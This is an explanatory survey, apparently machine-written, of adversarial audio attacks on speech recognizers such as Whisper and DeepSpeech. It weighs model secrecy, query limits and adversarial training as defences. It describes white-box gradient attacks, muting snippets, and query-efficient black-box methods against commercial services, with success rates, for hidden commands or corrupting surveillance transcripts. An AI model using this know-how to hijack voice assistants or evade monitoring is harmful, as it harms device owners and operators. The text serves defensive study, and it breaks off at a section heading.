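# Defences against adversarial audio in speech recognition: model secrecy, query limits and adversarial training

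## Speech recognizers, adversarial audio and what an attacker can know

A speech recognizer turns speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software, captioning, meeting transcription and some telephone surveillance use one. Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that a recognizer outputs the wrong text but a person hears little or nothing wrong. A company that runs a recognizer can defend it by keeping the model secret, limiting how often outsiders may send it recordings, or training it on adversarial audio paired with the correct transcripts. How effective each defence is depends on how the recognizer works and what the attacker knows about it.

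### From waveform to text

A microphone turns sound into a voltage, and a converter samples that voltage thousands of times a second. Whisper, the recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 samples a second. Its software cuts the samples into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates the ear by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. Taking the logarithm of these energies gives a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers with 80 rows and 100 columns for every second of sound.

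Some recognizers skip the spectrogram. HuBERT, for example, learns its own filters from the raw samples. Either way, a neural network called the encoder turns the input into a sequence of vectors, each describing the sound around one moment.

The remaining problem is that the spectrogram is much longer than the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the average word in natural conversation at about 250 milliseconds, or 25 columns of the spectrogram, while the average English word has only five letters. The training data also has no labels showing which column belongs to which letter. Two designs deal with this in different ways.

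In the older one the network outputs a label for every frame, where a frame is one time step of the encoder's output. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced the method, usually shortened to CTC. The labels are the letters plus a special "blank". Suppose someone speaks the word "dinner" and the network outputs these labels over fourteen frames, with a dash for the blank:

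d i – n n – n e r r r r – –

The software merges adjacent identical symbols and then drops the blanks, which leaves "dinner". Without the blank between the two groups of n, merging would produce "diner".

Many different label sequences, or alignments, collapse to the same word. CTC defines the probability of a transcript Y given audio X as a sum over all of them:

P(Y | X) = Σ (over alignments that collapse to Y) Π (over frames t) p(label at t | X)

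The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to make this loss small for the correct transcripts. The product inside the sum assumes that, given the audio, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at other frames. The network is therefore fast, because it can compute all frames at once, but it learns little about which words tend to follow others. Engineers often add a separate language model to compensate.

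Whisper belongs to the other family. Its encoder feeds a decoder, which outputs one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the audio and on all tokens so far:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = Π p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, X)

The sequence begins with a few control tokens that specify the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to include timestamps. The training loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens. This kind of decoder also learns a language model during training. Unlike in CTC, each token it predicts depends on the tokens before it, so an early error changes the context for every later prediction.

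A hybrid design, the recurrent neural network transducer, combines a frame-by-frame encoder with a small network that tracks the text so far. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, call it a dominant architecture for commercial systems that transcribe while the speaker is still talking.

All of these designs are in current use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compare 86 recognizers, 74 of them open, as of 27 March 2026. The open ones include 26 with CTC output, 8 transducers and 44 that decode token by token, 12 of which use a large language model as the decoder (a few mixed designs count twice). The most accurate open model decodes token by token and processes 525 seconds of audio per second of computing on their hardware, while the best CTC model processes 2,730.

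The designs also appear together. With *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta released both kinds of output on the same kind of encoder. In *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), a CTC layer drafts the transcript and a language model checks it. An attacker who knows only that a service transcribes English cannot tell which of these designs it uses.

### Adversarial audio in practice

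Let x be the original recording, f the recognizer and y the correct transcript, so that f(x) = y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second waveform quiet enough to escape notice. In the notation of *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an untargeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) ≠ y, so any wrong transcript will do. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = t, where t is a transcript the attacker chose beforehand.

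Targeted attacks are usually harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, gives the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer outputs anything else. For a targeted attack, "open" is a harder target than "clock".

A targeted attack is typically used to hide a command in other audio, such as music. A nearby voice assistant picks up the command, while people in the room hear only a song. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, mention a garage door that opens without the owner's knowledge; Abdullah and colleagues add smart locks and bank transactions. The corresponding use of an untargeted attack is to corrupt a transcript. If a caller knows that a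 surveillance system converts telephone calls into searchable text, any errors will do, as long as there are enough of them that a search for the words actually spoken finds nothing.

Two related kinds of attack fall outside the definition of adversarial audio. One sends commands by ultrasound, which microphones register but people cannot hear. The other distorts a spoken command until it sounds like noise to people, though a recognizer still transcribes it. *Did you hear that?* (2018) counts audio as adversarial only if a listener hears it and takes it for benign. The distinction matters for defence because ultrasound attacks exploit the microphone, and keeping the model secret does not fix that weakness.

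Adversarial audio can reach its target as a file or through the air. A file sent to an online transcription service arrives exactly as the attacker made it. Sound from a loudspeaker weakens with distance, mixes with echoes and background noise, and is distorted by both the loudspeaker and the microphone. Any of these can destroy a faint perturbation, so attackers plan for them. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), the attacker knows the range of rooms to expect, but not the exact room, and builds audio to work across that range. In *Imperio* (2019), the attacker makes many candidates offline and plays only the most robust. Telephone lines introduce compression and lost packets instead of echoes.

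### Word error rate and signal-to-noise ratio

Two numbers recur in nearly every experiment on this subject. One measures how wrong the transcript is, the other how faint the perturbation is.

The word error rate (WER) compares the recognizer's output with a correct transcript. It counts the smallest set of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separates the two, and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

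WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please close the garage door before you leave the house" and the recognizer outputs "please do clothes the garbage door before you leave house". Two words are wrong ("clothes", "garbage"), one is missing ("the") and one is extra ("do"). Four errors over ten words give a WER of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. For example, a one-word recording transcribed as three wrong words has a WER of 300%.

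A WER under attack means little without the WER on clean audio. Jurafsky and Martin list rough error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The most accurate model that Srivastav and colleagues tested averages 5.42% across a mix of English sources. A WER of 25% would therefore be a serious failure on an audiobook but normal for a dinner party recording.

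WER is also crude because it gives every word the same weight, so losing "not" counts no more than losing "um". It penalises harmless differences in formatting too. When Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring, WER fell by up to half on several datasets. WER is unsuitable for measuring targeted attacks, because a transcript can be badly garbled and still not contain the attacker's command. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the chosen transcript. Its abbreviation, ASR, is also the standard abbreviation for automatic speech recognition.

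The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) here treats the original recording as the signal and the perturbation as the noise:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the original / power of the perturbation), in decibels

Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, and a higher number means a fainter perturbation. At 27 dB the perturbation has about 1/500 of the power of the speech, and at 14 dB about 1/25. In 2024 Fang and colleagues reported an average of 21.91 dB for files sent to online services and 15.77 dB for audio played to voice-controlled devices. These averages correspond to roughly 1/155 and 1/38 of the power of the original, so the perturbations in the loudspeaker tests had about four times as much relative power. The targets also differed, so playing the audio through the air does not account for the whole difference.

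As Chen and colleagues point out, SNR measures how much the attacker changed the signal, not what a person perceives. Two perturbations of equal power can differ a good deal in how noticeable they are, so a listening test is better evidence of what people notice.

### Four levels of knowledge

The best-equipped attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that fully determine what the model does. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights to compute gradients, which show how each small change to the waveform would move the output towards the desired transcript. The attacker doesn't need to steal the weights if they are public, as Whisper's are.

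An attacker without the weights can still send recordings to the recognizer and see the output. Each recording sent is a query. Some systems return scores along with the text. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a recording of "lock" returns LOCK 90%, LOOK 7%, LOKK 3%. Scores help the attacker because they show progress before the transcript changes. If a small alteration lowers LOCK from 90% to 88%, the attacker knows to keep going in that direction.

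A system that returns only the transcript reveals much less. An attacker in the same position would see "lock" both before and after, and would learn something only when the word changed. The least informed attacker sees nothing at all. A caller trying to defeat telephone surveillance, for example, has no access to the system and no way to check whether the trick worked.

The names for these levels are less settled than the levels themselves, though the use of "white-box" is fairly consistent. "Black-box" sometimes means that the attacker sees only the transcript, as in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021), and sometimes that the attacker also sees scores. Abdullah and colleagues classify attacks by which parts of the pipeline the attacker knows, with separate "grey-box" and "no-box" categories, while Fang and colleagues classify them by what the attacker gets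 back. A score-based attack by Taori and colleagues is therefore grey-box in the first scheme and black-box in the second. The broad usage is more convenient. Under it, a black-box attacker lacks the weights and sees at most the outputs, and a zero-query attack is a black-box attack prepared without sending anything to the target.

Keeping a model secret denies an attacker its weights, and so the direct way to compute its gradients. The attacker can still see the outputs, because a public service has to return them to its users. A secret model may also resemble a public one. Srivastav and colleagues count 32% of the open recognizers on their leaderboard as derived from Whisper's pretrained encoder, its architecture or both, and a company can just as easily build a private product on the same public base.

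Query limits restrict how many outputs an attacker can get from a recognizer. Every query uses the attacker's money or time and appears in the operator's logs, so the operator can charge for queries, cap them or monitor for suspicious traffic. Each of these sets a query budget, the number of attempts an attacker can make before being stopped. Withholding the scores makes each attempt less informative. But query limits don't stop an attacker who needs no feedback. Such an attacker can build adversarial audio on a substitute model of their own and rely on transfer, the success of that audio against a different recognizer.

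Adversarial training changes the model f but not what the attacker knows. It aims to make f(x + δ) = y regardless of who made δ or how, so it is the only one of the three defences that could in principle help against attackers at every level of knowledge. However, an attacker who obtains the new model's weights can compute gradients on that model too.

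## What hiding the model takes away from an attacker

Hiding a recognizer's weights denies an attacker access to its gradients. The protection this gives depends on how much the gradients help the attacker, so this section starts with the attack with full access to the model.

### The attack with full access

The attacker starts by choosing a loss. The one that the developers used in training will do:

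L(x, y) = −log P(y | x)

An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss of the correct transcript, and a targeted attacker tries to lower the loss of the chosen transcript t.

Hiding the model also takes away the gradient, which shows how fast the loss changes as the attacker raises each audio sample. A five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, so its gradient is a list of 80,000 numbers. Training software already computes gradients for the weights by working backwards from the loss through the network's layers. An attacker who has the model can continue back through the spectrogram to the waveform and get all 80,000 values in a single pass.

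The attacker then changes every sample slightly in the useful direction, cuts back any change that has grown too large, and starts again from the new waveform. This is projected gradient descent. In its most common form, each round updates the perturbation δ as follows:

δ ← clip_ε( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(x + δ, y)) )

The symbol ∇_δ L is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each sample. The step size is α, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any sample. If ε is 0.005 and a step takes one value of δ to 0.0053, the projection step clips it back to 0.005. For a targeted attack, t replaces y and the plus sign before α becomes a minus.

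Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran 200 rounds of this attack against Whisper. They also used a version that limits the perturbation's total power instead of its largest value. In that version, the projection scales the whole perturbation down.

Repeating the gradient step matters when an attacker wants a specific transcript. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried a single step against DeepSpeech, an open recognizer with CTC output. The step could produce a wrong transcript but not a chosen one, because the loss soon stopped falling in that direction.

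Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the perturbation and does as much damage as it can within that limit. Carlini and Wagner wanted the reverse, the quietest perturbation that produces a given sentence. Their objective was:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation and the second is the loss for the target sentence. The constant c sets how much extra energy the attacker will accept for a lower loss. The constraint limits the peak of the perturbation to τ, in decibels relative to the peak of the recording. Each time the attack succeeded, the researchers lowered τ and continued until they could find no quieter solution.

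### What full access has achieved

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong sentences as targets for each. Every attack made DeepSpeech output the target sentence exactly. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below that of the recording, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. Each file took about an hour to produce on one consumer graphics card. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier, and a perturbation more than 45 dB below the recording was enough.

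However, adding a little random noise to these files removed the hidden sentence, as did playing them through a loudspeaker. A refined loss made the attack quieter, averaging −38 dB, but also fitted it more closely to one exact system. It worked reliably only if DeepSpeech picked the most likely label at every frame. With a decoder that compared several candidate transcripts, the output often moved towards the target without matching it.

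In a later listening test, participants reported noise in 66% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial files, against 19% of clean ones. The test comes from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a 2019 paper in which Qin and colleagues hid the perturbation under louder sounds. A loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For each short stretch of the recording, the attack estimates how much sound the speech can cover at each frequency, and penalises only the part of the perturbation above that threshold. The perturbation can therefore be quite powerful where the speech covers it.

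All 1,000 attacks succeeded against Lingvo, a Google recognizer that decodes token by token, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without any error. Participants reported noise in 23% of the adversarial files, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that for clean audio.

When played in simulated rooms that the attacker had not seen, neither these masked files nor Carlini and Wagner's ever produced the target. When Qin and colleagues optimised for many rooms at once and then applied masking, about half succeeded, but listeners heard noise in 83% of them. This trade-off may have eased since. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) reports that making a perturbation less audible tended to make it survive playback better, though this took far more computation.

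Whisper was trained on far more varied audio than older recognizers such as DeepSpeech and Lingvo. It copes well with ordinary noise, but may not be harder to fool with a deliberate attack. Olivier and Raj compared the effects of white noise and gradient attacks on the same 75 recordings. The white noise had as much power as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB), while the adversarial perturbation had 1/10,000 of the speech's power (40 dB).

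| Whisper model (multilingual, 2022) | WER, clean | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, gradient attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

At every size, the gradient attack did slightly more damage than noise ten thousand times as powerful. This is probably the clearest measure of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. The gradient shows which changes to the audio will affect the transcript, so the attack needs far less power than random noise, which spreads its energy over directions that mostly make no difference.

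Targeted attacks on the same five models succeeded on 53% to 82% of a sample of only 17 recordings. The figures for the two largest models are also doubtful, because Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes above 30 dB, yet their averages for these models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB.

Later work has removed most of the doubt about targeted attacks. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked three trained versions of Whisper with the Carlini-Wagner method and a masking method. Whisper output the exact target sentence for 92% to 100% of recordings.

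Liao, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports an untargeted attack that raised the WER of Whisper-small from 4.75% to 61% with only 50 rounds of projected gradient descent. Another attack in the paper's comparison reached 99.5% by muting Whisper. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special end token, so an attacker can use gradients to build a short sound that, when played before the speech, makes Whisper output this token first.

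The same muting sound can work on many different recordings. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained one snippet for each of two small English-only Whisper models, and the snippets muted the models on 93% and 94% of test clips from recorded talks. The attacker therefore needs the weights only while building the snippet. If a company's weights leak even for a day, attackers can keep using snippets they built that day until the company changes the model.

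### Which step fails without the weights

Most of the attack needs no access to the target. The attacker still has the original recording and the desired transcript, can change and clip samples on any computer, and can check the result with one query. But the attacker can't compute the gradient, because working backwards through the layers requires the numbers in them. If the service returns only text, the attacker can't evaluate the loss either.

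If a service returns scores, an attacker could naively estimate the gradient by changing one sample slightly, sending the recording, seeing how the score moves, and repeating this for every sample. One gradient for a five-second recording would take about 80,000 queries, and 200 rounds would take 16 million. A white-box attacker gets the same information from 200 backward passes, which took Olivier and Raj about two minutes per recording on Whisper medium.

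Attackers have found three ways to work around the missing gradient. They can estimate it by changing many audio samples at once, which takes far fewer queries than changing them one at a time. They can compute it on a substitute model and hope that the resulting audio also fools the target. Or they can do without it and exploit processing that all recognizers share, such as the reduction of sound to a few frequency bands.

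All of these are worse for an attacker than having the weights, sometimes much worse. Wong and Shen trained one snippet on Whisper small and played it to Whisper tiny, and did the same in reverse. Neither snippet silenced the other model on any clip, although the two models have the same design and come from the same developer. Wong and Shen tested only these two sizes, mostly with single runs, so the result may not hold for the larger models.

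In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure to transfer between different designs. They used the gradients of wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer with CTC output, to train a generator that perturbs live speech. The perturbations raised that model's WER from 2% to as much as 35.6%. On Whisper-small, the same perturbations and three variants left the WER within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%. But on HuBERT, a closer relative of wav2vec 2.0, they pushed the WER up to 19%.

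Secrecy rules out the easiest and most reliable attack, and an attacker who picks the wrong substitute model may fail completely. It protects less when the hidden model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, which is the case *TransferBreaker* (2026) addresses.

### How long the weights stay hidden

Secrecy also helps only while the weights stay private. They can leak through a break-in to the company's servers, a dishonest employee or a careless partner. The best-known leak involved a language model rather than a speech recognizer. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. A company can't recall leaked weights, but it can replace the model. If it only fine-tunes the leaked one, attackers still have a model closely related to the new one.

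Recognizers that work offline are harder to keep secret, because the developer has to store the model's weights on every customer's device. The developer can encrypt the file, but a phone, for example, has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the attacker owns the phone. Protected hardware makes extraction harder and more expensive, but once one person extracts the weights, copies can circulate. An attacker with a copy has full white-box access to the recognizer on the phone. The larger recognizer on the company's servers may be a different model, in which case the extracted one is only a substitute, though perhaps a good one.

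An attacker can also try to steal a model by sending many recordings to the service, keeping the transcripts, and training a copy on the pairs. The amount of audio isn't prohibitive. The wav2vec 2.0 model in Xie and colleagues' experiments learned to transcribe from 960 hours of labelled speech, after pretraining on unlabelled recordings. At an illustrative price of half a cent per minute, transcribing 960 hours would cost $288.

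It is less clear what the attacker gains by paying for the service's transcripts. Accurate transcripts of read English are available free, so the service mainly adds its own characteristic mistakes. The attacker needs gradients similar to the target's, but a copy trained on these mistakes may imitate the target's behaviour without having such gradients. There is much less evidence on stealing speech recognizers than on stealing image classifiers or language models.

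Experiments with exact copies suggest that an attacker's copy of a hidden model would have to be very good, at least for targeted attacks. Computers can store numbers in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, which slightly changes the rounding at every layer. Pizarro and colleagues made targeted audio for Whisper running in 32-bit format, where all 100 attacks succeeded, and then ran the same weights in two 16-bit formats. The exact target failed to appear for 72 recordings in one format and 61 in the other. If rounding alone can do this, attacks made on a copy built from transcripts will presumably fail far more often. However, the audio was optimised to be quiet and to work in one format, so it needed no safety margin, and an attacker who expects differences can allow for them.

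### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret. Security researchers have generalised this to the rule that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

Model weights make a poor secret key, even though a company can publish its architecture and hide only the weights, just as a cipher's users publish the algorithm and hide only the key. Replacing the weights means training the model again, which takes far longer than changing a key. An attacker also doesn't need the exact weights, because a model that is almost right can be a useful substitute, as the 19% WER on HuBERT shows, whereas an almost correct key is useless. And an attacker can learn something about the weights from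 every transcript a public recognizer returns.

For this reason, researchers who propose a defence usually test it against an adaptive attacker who has the weights and knows the defence. Pizarro and colleagues' paper shows how good a defence can look without such a test. Their defence uses the rounding effect. The recognizer either chooses a number format at random for each recording, or transcribes the recording in all three formats and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. Against attackers who plan for a single format, the alarm separates adversarial from clean audio well on several recognizers, and random choice spoils many attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

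The attacker then minimised the average loss over all three formats at once, and every attack succeeded. On the German CTC models with detailed results, the rounding check detected attacks no better than chance, and the perturbation was only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than before. Combining the check with a second detector worked better. The attacker could still evade both, but in the most demanding combination the perturbation was about as strong as the speech itself, so any listener would notice it. Without these adaptive attacks, both the rounding check alone and the combined defence would have looked successful.

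A defence may survive a white-box attack only because the tester, despite knowing the weights, used a weak attack. Some defences pass the audio through a neural codec, which compresses sound by rounding its internal values to entries in a series of tables. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) compares three attacks that use the same update and differ only in how they compute the gradient. Replacing a crude approximation with one that models the rounding substantially changed how robustness appeared to vary with the number of tables. The update rule also matters. In *TransferBreaker*, projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps usually caused fewer errors than a variant called A-PGD.

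A company can run the white-box test without publishing its weights, and can keep the model secret afterwards. The word error rate from that test estimates the rate the company would face under attack if the weights leaked.

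## How black-box attacks use queries, and how many they need

An attacker without the model's weights can send a recording to the recognizer, check the output, alter the recording and try again. In 2019 a targeted attack of this kind took about 300,000 queries and usually failed. By 2024 researchers reported attacks that took a few hundred queries or fewer. Better search methods explain much of the drop, but some later researchers also chose an easier task.

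### What one query reveals

The most informative output is the full set of logits, the raw scores that a recognizer such as DeepSpeech computes for every letter at every frame. An attacker who sees the logits can calculate the loss for any target sentence and see it decrease long before the transcript changes.

Commercial services return much less information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested five of them. Google and Microsoft returned a confidence score with each transcript, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the transcript. A confidence score usually describes only the chosen transcript, so it helps an attacker less than logits do.

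With only a transcript, the attacker's problem changes shape. Zheng and colleagues write the objective for a targeted attack as:

minimise D(x\*, x) if f(x\*) = t, and +∞ otherwise

Here x\* is the altered recording and D is its distance from the original, x. The value is infinite for almost every recording, because very few produce exactly the target, t. Missing it by even one word makes the value infinite. The attacker can learn which direction to move only from queries at the edge of the small region where the recognizer outputs t, because a slight change there can move the recording in or out.

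Speech recognizers can also return no text, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the boundary between two outputs. An image classifier always assigns a class, so an attacker can gradually change an image from one class to another and find where the label switches. Between two spoken commands there may be a wide gap in which the recognizer returns nothing, and the attacker learns nothing from queries inside it. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the difference with two mixtures. Google's image classifier labelled a blend of a cat picture and a dog picture 89% cat and 11% dog, but Google's speech service returned nothing for a mix of recordings of "stop" and "backward".

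A wrong transcript can still help an attacker, because the number of wrong characters shows how close it is to the target. If the target is "backward", for example, "back what" is closer than "stop". Attackers who count wrong characters learn more from each query than those who only check whether the transcript matches.

### Evolution and estimated gradients

Taori and colleagues' 2019 attack uses DeepSpeech's logits. It begins with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of copies of the recording, each with different random changes. The attacker queries the recognizer with every copy, computes each copy's loss, keeps the best copies, combines them and adds new random changes. Over many generations, the transcripts move towards the target. Random changes rarely fix the last few letters, so the attacker switches to estimating the gradient.

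Taori and colleagues changed a small random selection of audio samples, one at a time, and measured how each change moved the loss. Some later attacks instead change all the samples at once, in random directions:

g ≈ (1/Q) Σ (over q = 1 … Q) [ L(x + σu_q, t) − L(x, t) ] / σ · u_q

Each u_q is a random waveform, σ scales it down, and Q is the number of waveforms. A waveform that raises the loss gets a positive weight and one that lowers it gets a negative weight, so the weighted average points roughly along the true gradient.

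The accuracy of a gradient estimated from queries depends on the number of queries, Q, and the number of values the attacker can change, d. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(Q / (Q + d)), where 1 means perfect agreement. For the 80,000 samples of a five-second recording, 100 queries give a cosine of only 0.035, so each step makes only a little progress. If the attacker could describe the useful changes with 800 numbers, the same 100 queries would give 0.33. Much of the later work amounts to finding such a description.

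Zheng and colleagues report that Taori and colleagues' attack succeeded on 35% of recordings, using about 300,000 queries for each. When Zheng and colleagues ran it themselves with 100,000 or 200,000 queries, it succeeded on 3 of 30 recordings. A later attack that also used logits but estimated the gradient more selectively succeeded on 19 of the same 30. The noise added to the successful files was fairly quiet, with an average SNR of over 18 dB for both attacks. Neither attack would work against a commercial service, because no such service returns logits.

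### Searching with transcripts alone

Zheng and colleagues' attack, Occam, avoids the flat part of the problem by starting from audio that the recognizer already transcribes as the target command. The attacker makes this audio by having a text-to-speech program speak the command, for instance "open the door". The attacker then changes the audio to sound like something else, such as a song, while keeping the transcript the same.

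The attacker first uses a few queries to find a blend of command and song that the recognizer only just transcribes as the command. The attacker then tries random changes, biased towards the song, and keeps a change only if the recognizer still outputs the command. Later changes are larger in the parts of the audio where earlier ones succeeded.

This method works poorly on tens of thousands of samples, so Occam splits them into groups and changes only one group at a time. On the five commercial services, Occam reached an average SNR of 14.37 dB, while a similar evolutionary attack without the splitting reached 7.11 dB with the same number of queries. The abstract's figure of 14.23 dB also covers services that identify speakers.

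Occam succeeded on all ten commands on every service, after 10,000 queries per command on Google and 30,000 on the others. A 100% success rate is guaranteed for any attack that starts from working audio and rejects every change that makes it fail, and five other transcript-only attacks in the same comparison also reached it. The queries make the perturbation fainter, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the better measure for comparing these attacks.

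Results on that measure varied a good deal by service and by phrase. Occam averaged 17.84 dB on Alibaba but only 10.74 dB on Microsoft and 11.22 dB on iFlytek. In a larger test on Alibaba with 60 commands, "what time is it" reached 38 dB and "turn off the window" only 9 dB.

Zheng and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to listen to Occam's output at different SNRs. At 16 dB, the volunteers reported hearing speech in 26% of responses and recognised more than half of the command after one hearing in 3%. At 8 dB, the figures were 85% and 31%. An attacker who runs out of queries early would therefore still have a file that fools the recognizer, but people would be more likely to notice it. In a separate listening test that compared Occam with other attacks, listeners reported speech in 27% of responses, but the researchers had used 200,000 queries on each of those files.

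Untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries. Occam changed the transcript on all five services with 200 queries, at an average SNR of about 32 dB. Simpler methods did nearly as well, since perturbing the audio in almost any direction leads to some wrong transcript.

In 2022, a different search method greatly reduced the number of queries needed for targeted attacks. *When Evil Calls*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, describes TAINT, which sends adversarial audio through a video call. TAINT also uses only transcripts, but it estimates gradients from random directions and takes larger steps in directions that keep helping. Against Google's service, through five calling programs, it succeeded close to 100% of the time in under 1,500 queries, at an average SNR of 16.69 dB.

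Video calls make the search harder, because the software compresses the sound, filters out some frequencies and sometimes loses packets. Liu and colleagues ran eight earlier attacks through Zoom, using the query counts from the attacks' original papers. Six failed in all ten attempts, one succeeded once, and Occam succeeded every time. But Occam's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on Google's service was 9.42 dB, compared with the 15.33 dB that Zheng and colleagues reported without a call. This means the perturbation had nearly four times as much power relative to the signal. Most of these attacks were not designed for calls, so the failures mainly show how much the channel matters.

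### Searching over phonemes and linguistic features

Guo and colleagues' PhantomSound attack adds short pieces of speech instead of making arbitrary changes to the waveform. The attacker starts from a command that the victim speaks and adds clips of 50 to 300 milliseconds, roughly the length of a phoneme (a single speech sound). The attacker keeps a clip if it brings the transcript closer to the target, measured in characters. In the paper's example, the transcript moves from "stop" through "stopwhat", "stalk what" and "back what" to "backward". Every intermediate recording sounds enough like speech for the recognizer to return some text, so the attacker avoids the gap where it returns nothing.

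This produces a working perturbation, but often a loud one. To make it fainter, the attacker estimates a gradient from transcripts alone, recording only whether the transcript still meets the goal after each random change, rather than how much the loss changes. If the recording is exactly on a smooth boundary between success and failure, this takes about 1.6 times as many queries to estimate the gradient as accurately as full scores would. Reaching the boundary and staying there is the hard part. PhantomSound also reuses each estimate for several steps, while the method it builds on uses each estimate for only one.

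Guo and colleagues compared PhantomSound with other untargeted attacks on two versions of DeepSpeech, using ten commands. PhantomSound, which works without scores, took 185 and 226 queries. An attack with access to scores took 206 and 197, and a white-box attack took 90 and 75. An attack that started from random noise never finished, because the recognizer kept returning empty transcripts. Hiding the scores would therefore have done very little to protect DeepSpeech from untargeted attacks on short commands.

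An untargeted adversarial example took 301 queries on average against the commercial services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Some of these successes were trivial, such as "right" becoming "write" or "yes" becoming "yeah", which would not hinder a person reading the transcript.

Targeted attacks took an average of between 1,229 queries on Amazon and 1,997 on Google. These averages cover only four pairs of phrases, three of which differ in a single word, such as "turn right" and "turn left". They also exclude failed attacks. On Google and IBM, the attack never turned "call mom" into "call 911", and Guo and colleagues report an overall success rate of 68% for targeted attacks. Their measure of perturbation size cannot be converted to an SNR without the power of each recording.

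The time per query varied even more than the number of queries. Google returned a transcript in about 0.3 seconds, so a targeted attack took under ten minutes. Amazon took 26 seconds because each file had to pass through its storage service, and the same kind of attack took about nine hours.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, searched the linguistic features inside a text-to-speech program instead of the waveform. These features are a compact set of numbers that represent what to say, and the program computes them from text before producing sound. ALIF changes them while the program speaks the target command. The attacker owns the text-to-speech program and can compute its gradients exactly, so finding the changes that distort the speech most takes no queries. The attacker uses queries only to check that the commercial recognizer still transcribes the command.

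ALIF used about 35 queries per audio file, with a cap of 50. At its best settings, it succeeded on 46 of 48 attempts (95.8%) across systems from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. The average success rate over all seven settings was about 91%. The researchers made ten files for each command and kept the best, so each command took about 350 queries. A version that used only one query per file, to check the finished audio, worked for about a third of the commands. Another version, for audio played through loudspeakers, used 400 queries because it tested 20 candidates in each of ten rounds, both with and without added noise. At its best settings, this version succeeded on 81.3% of attempts from 15 centimetres away.

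ALIF also differs from the other attacks in that it makes a spoken command hard for people to understand but does not hide it in innocent audio. Such distorted commands fall outside the usual definition of adversarial audio. People may still be able to understand ALIF's commands. Twenty volunteers rated the audio at 1.0 on a scale from 0 (incomprehensible) to 4, but the five native English speakers among them rated it at 1.7 and transcribed it with a word error rate of 55%. Several of the paper's reviewers found the samples easy to understand.

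### Queries spent on a substitute model

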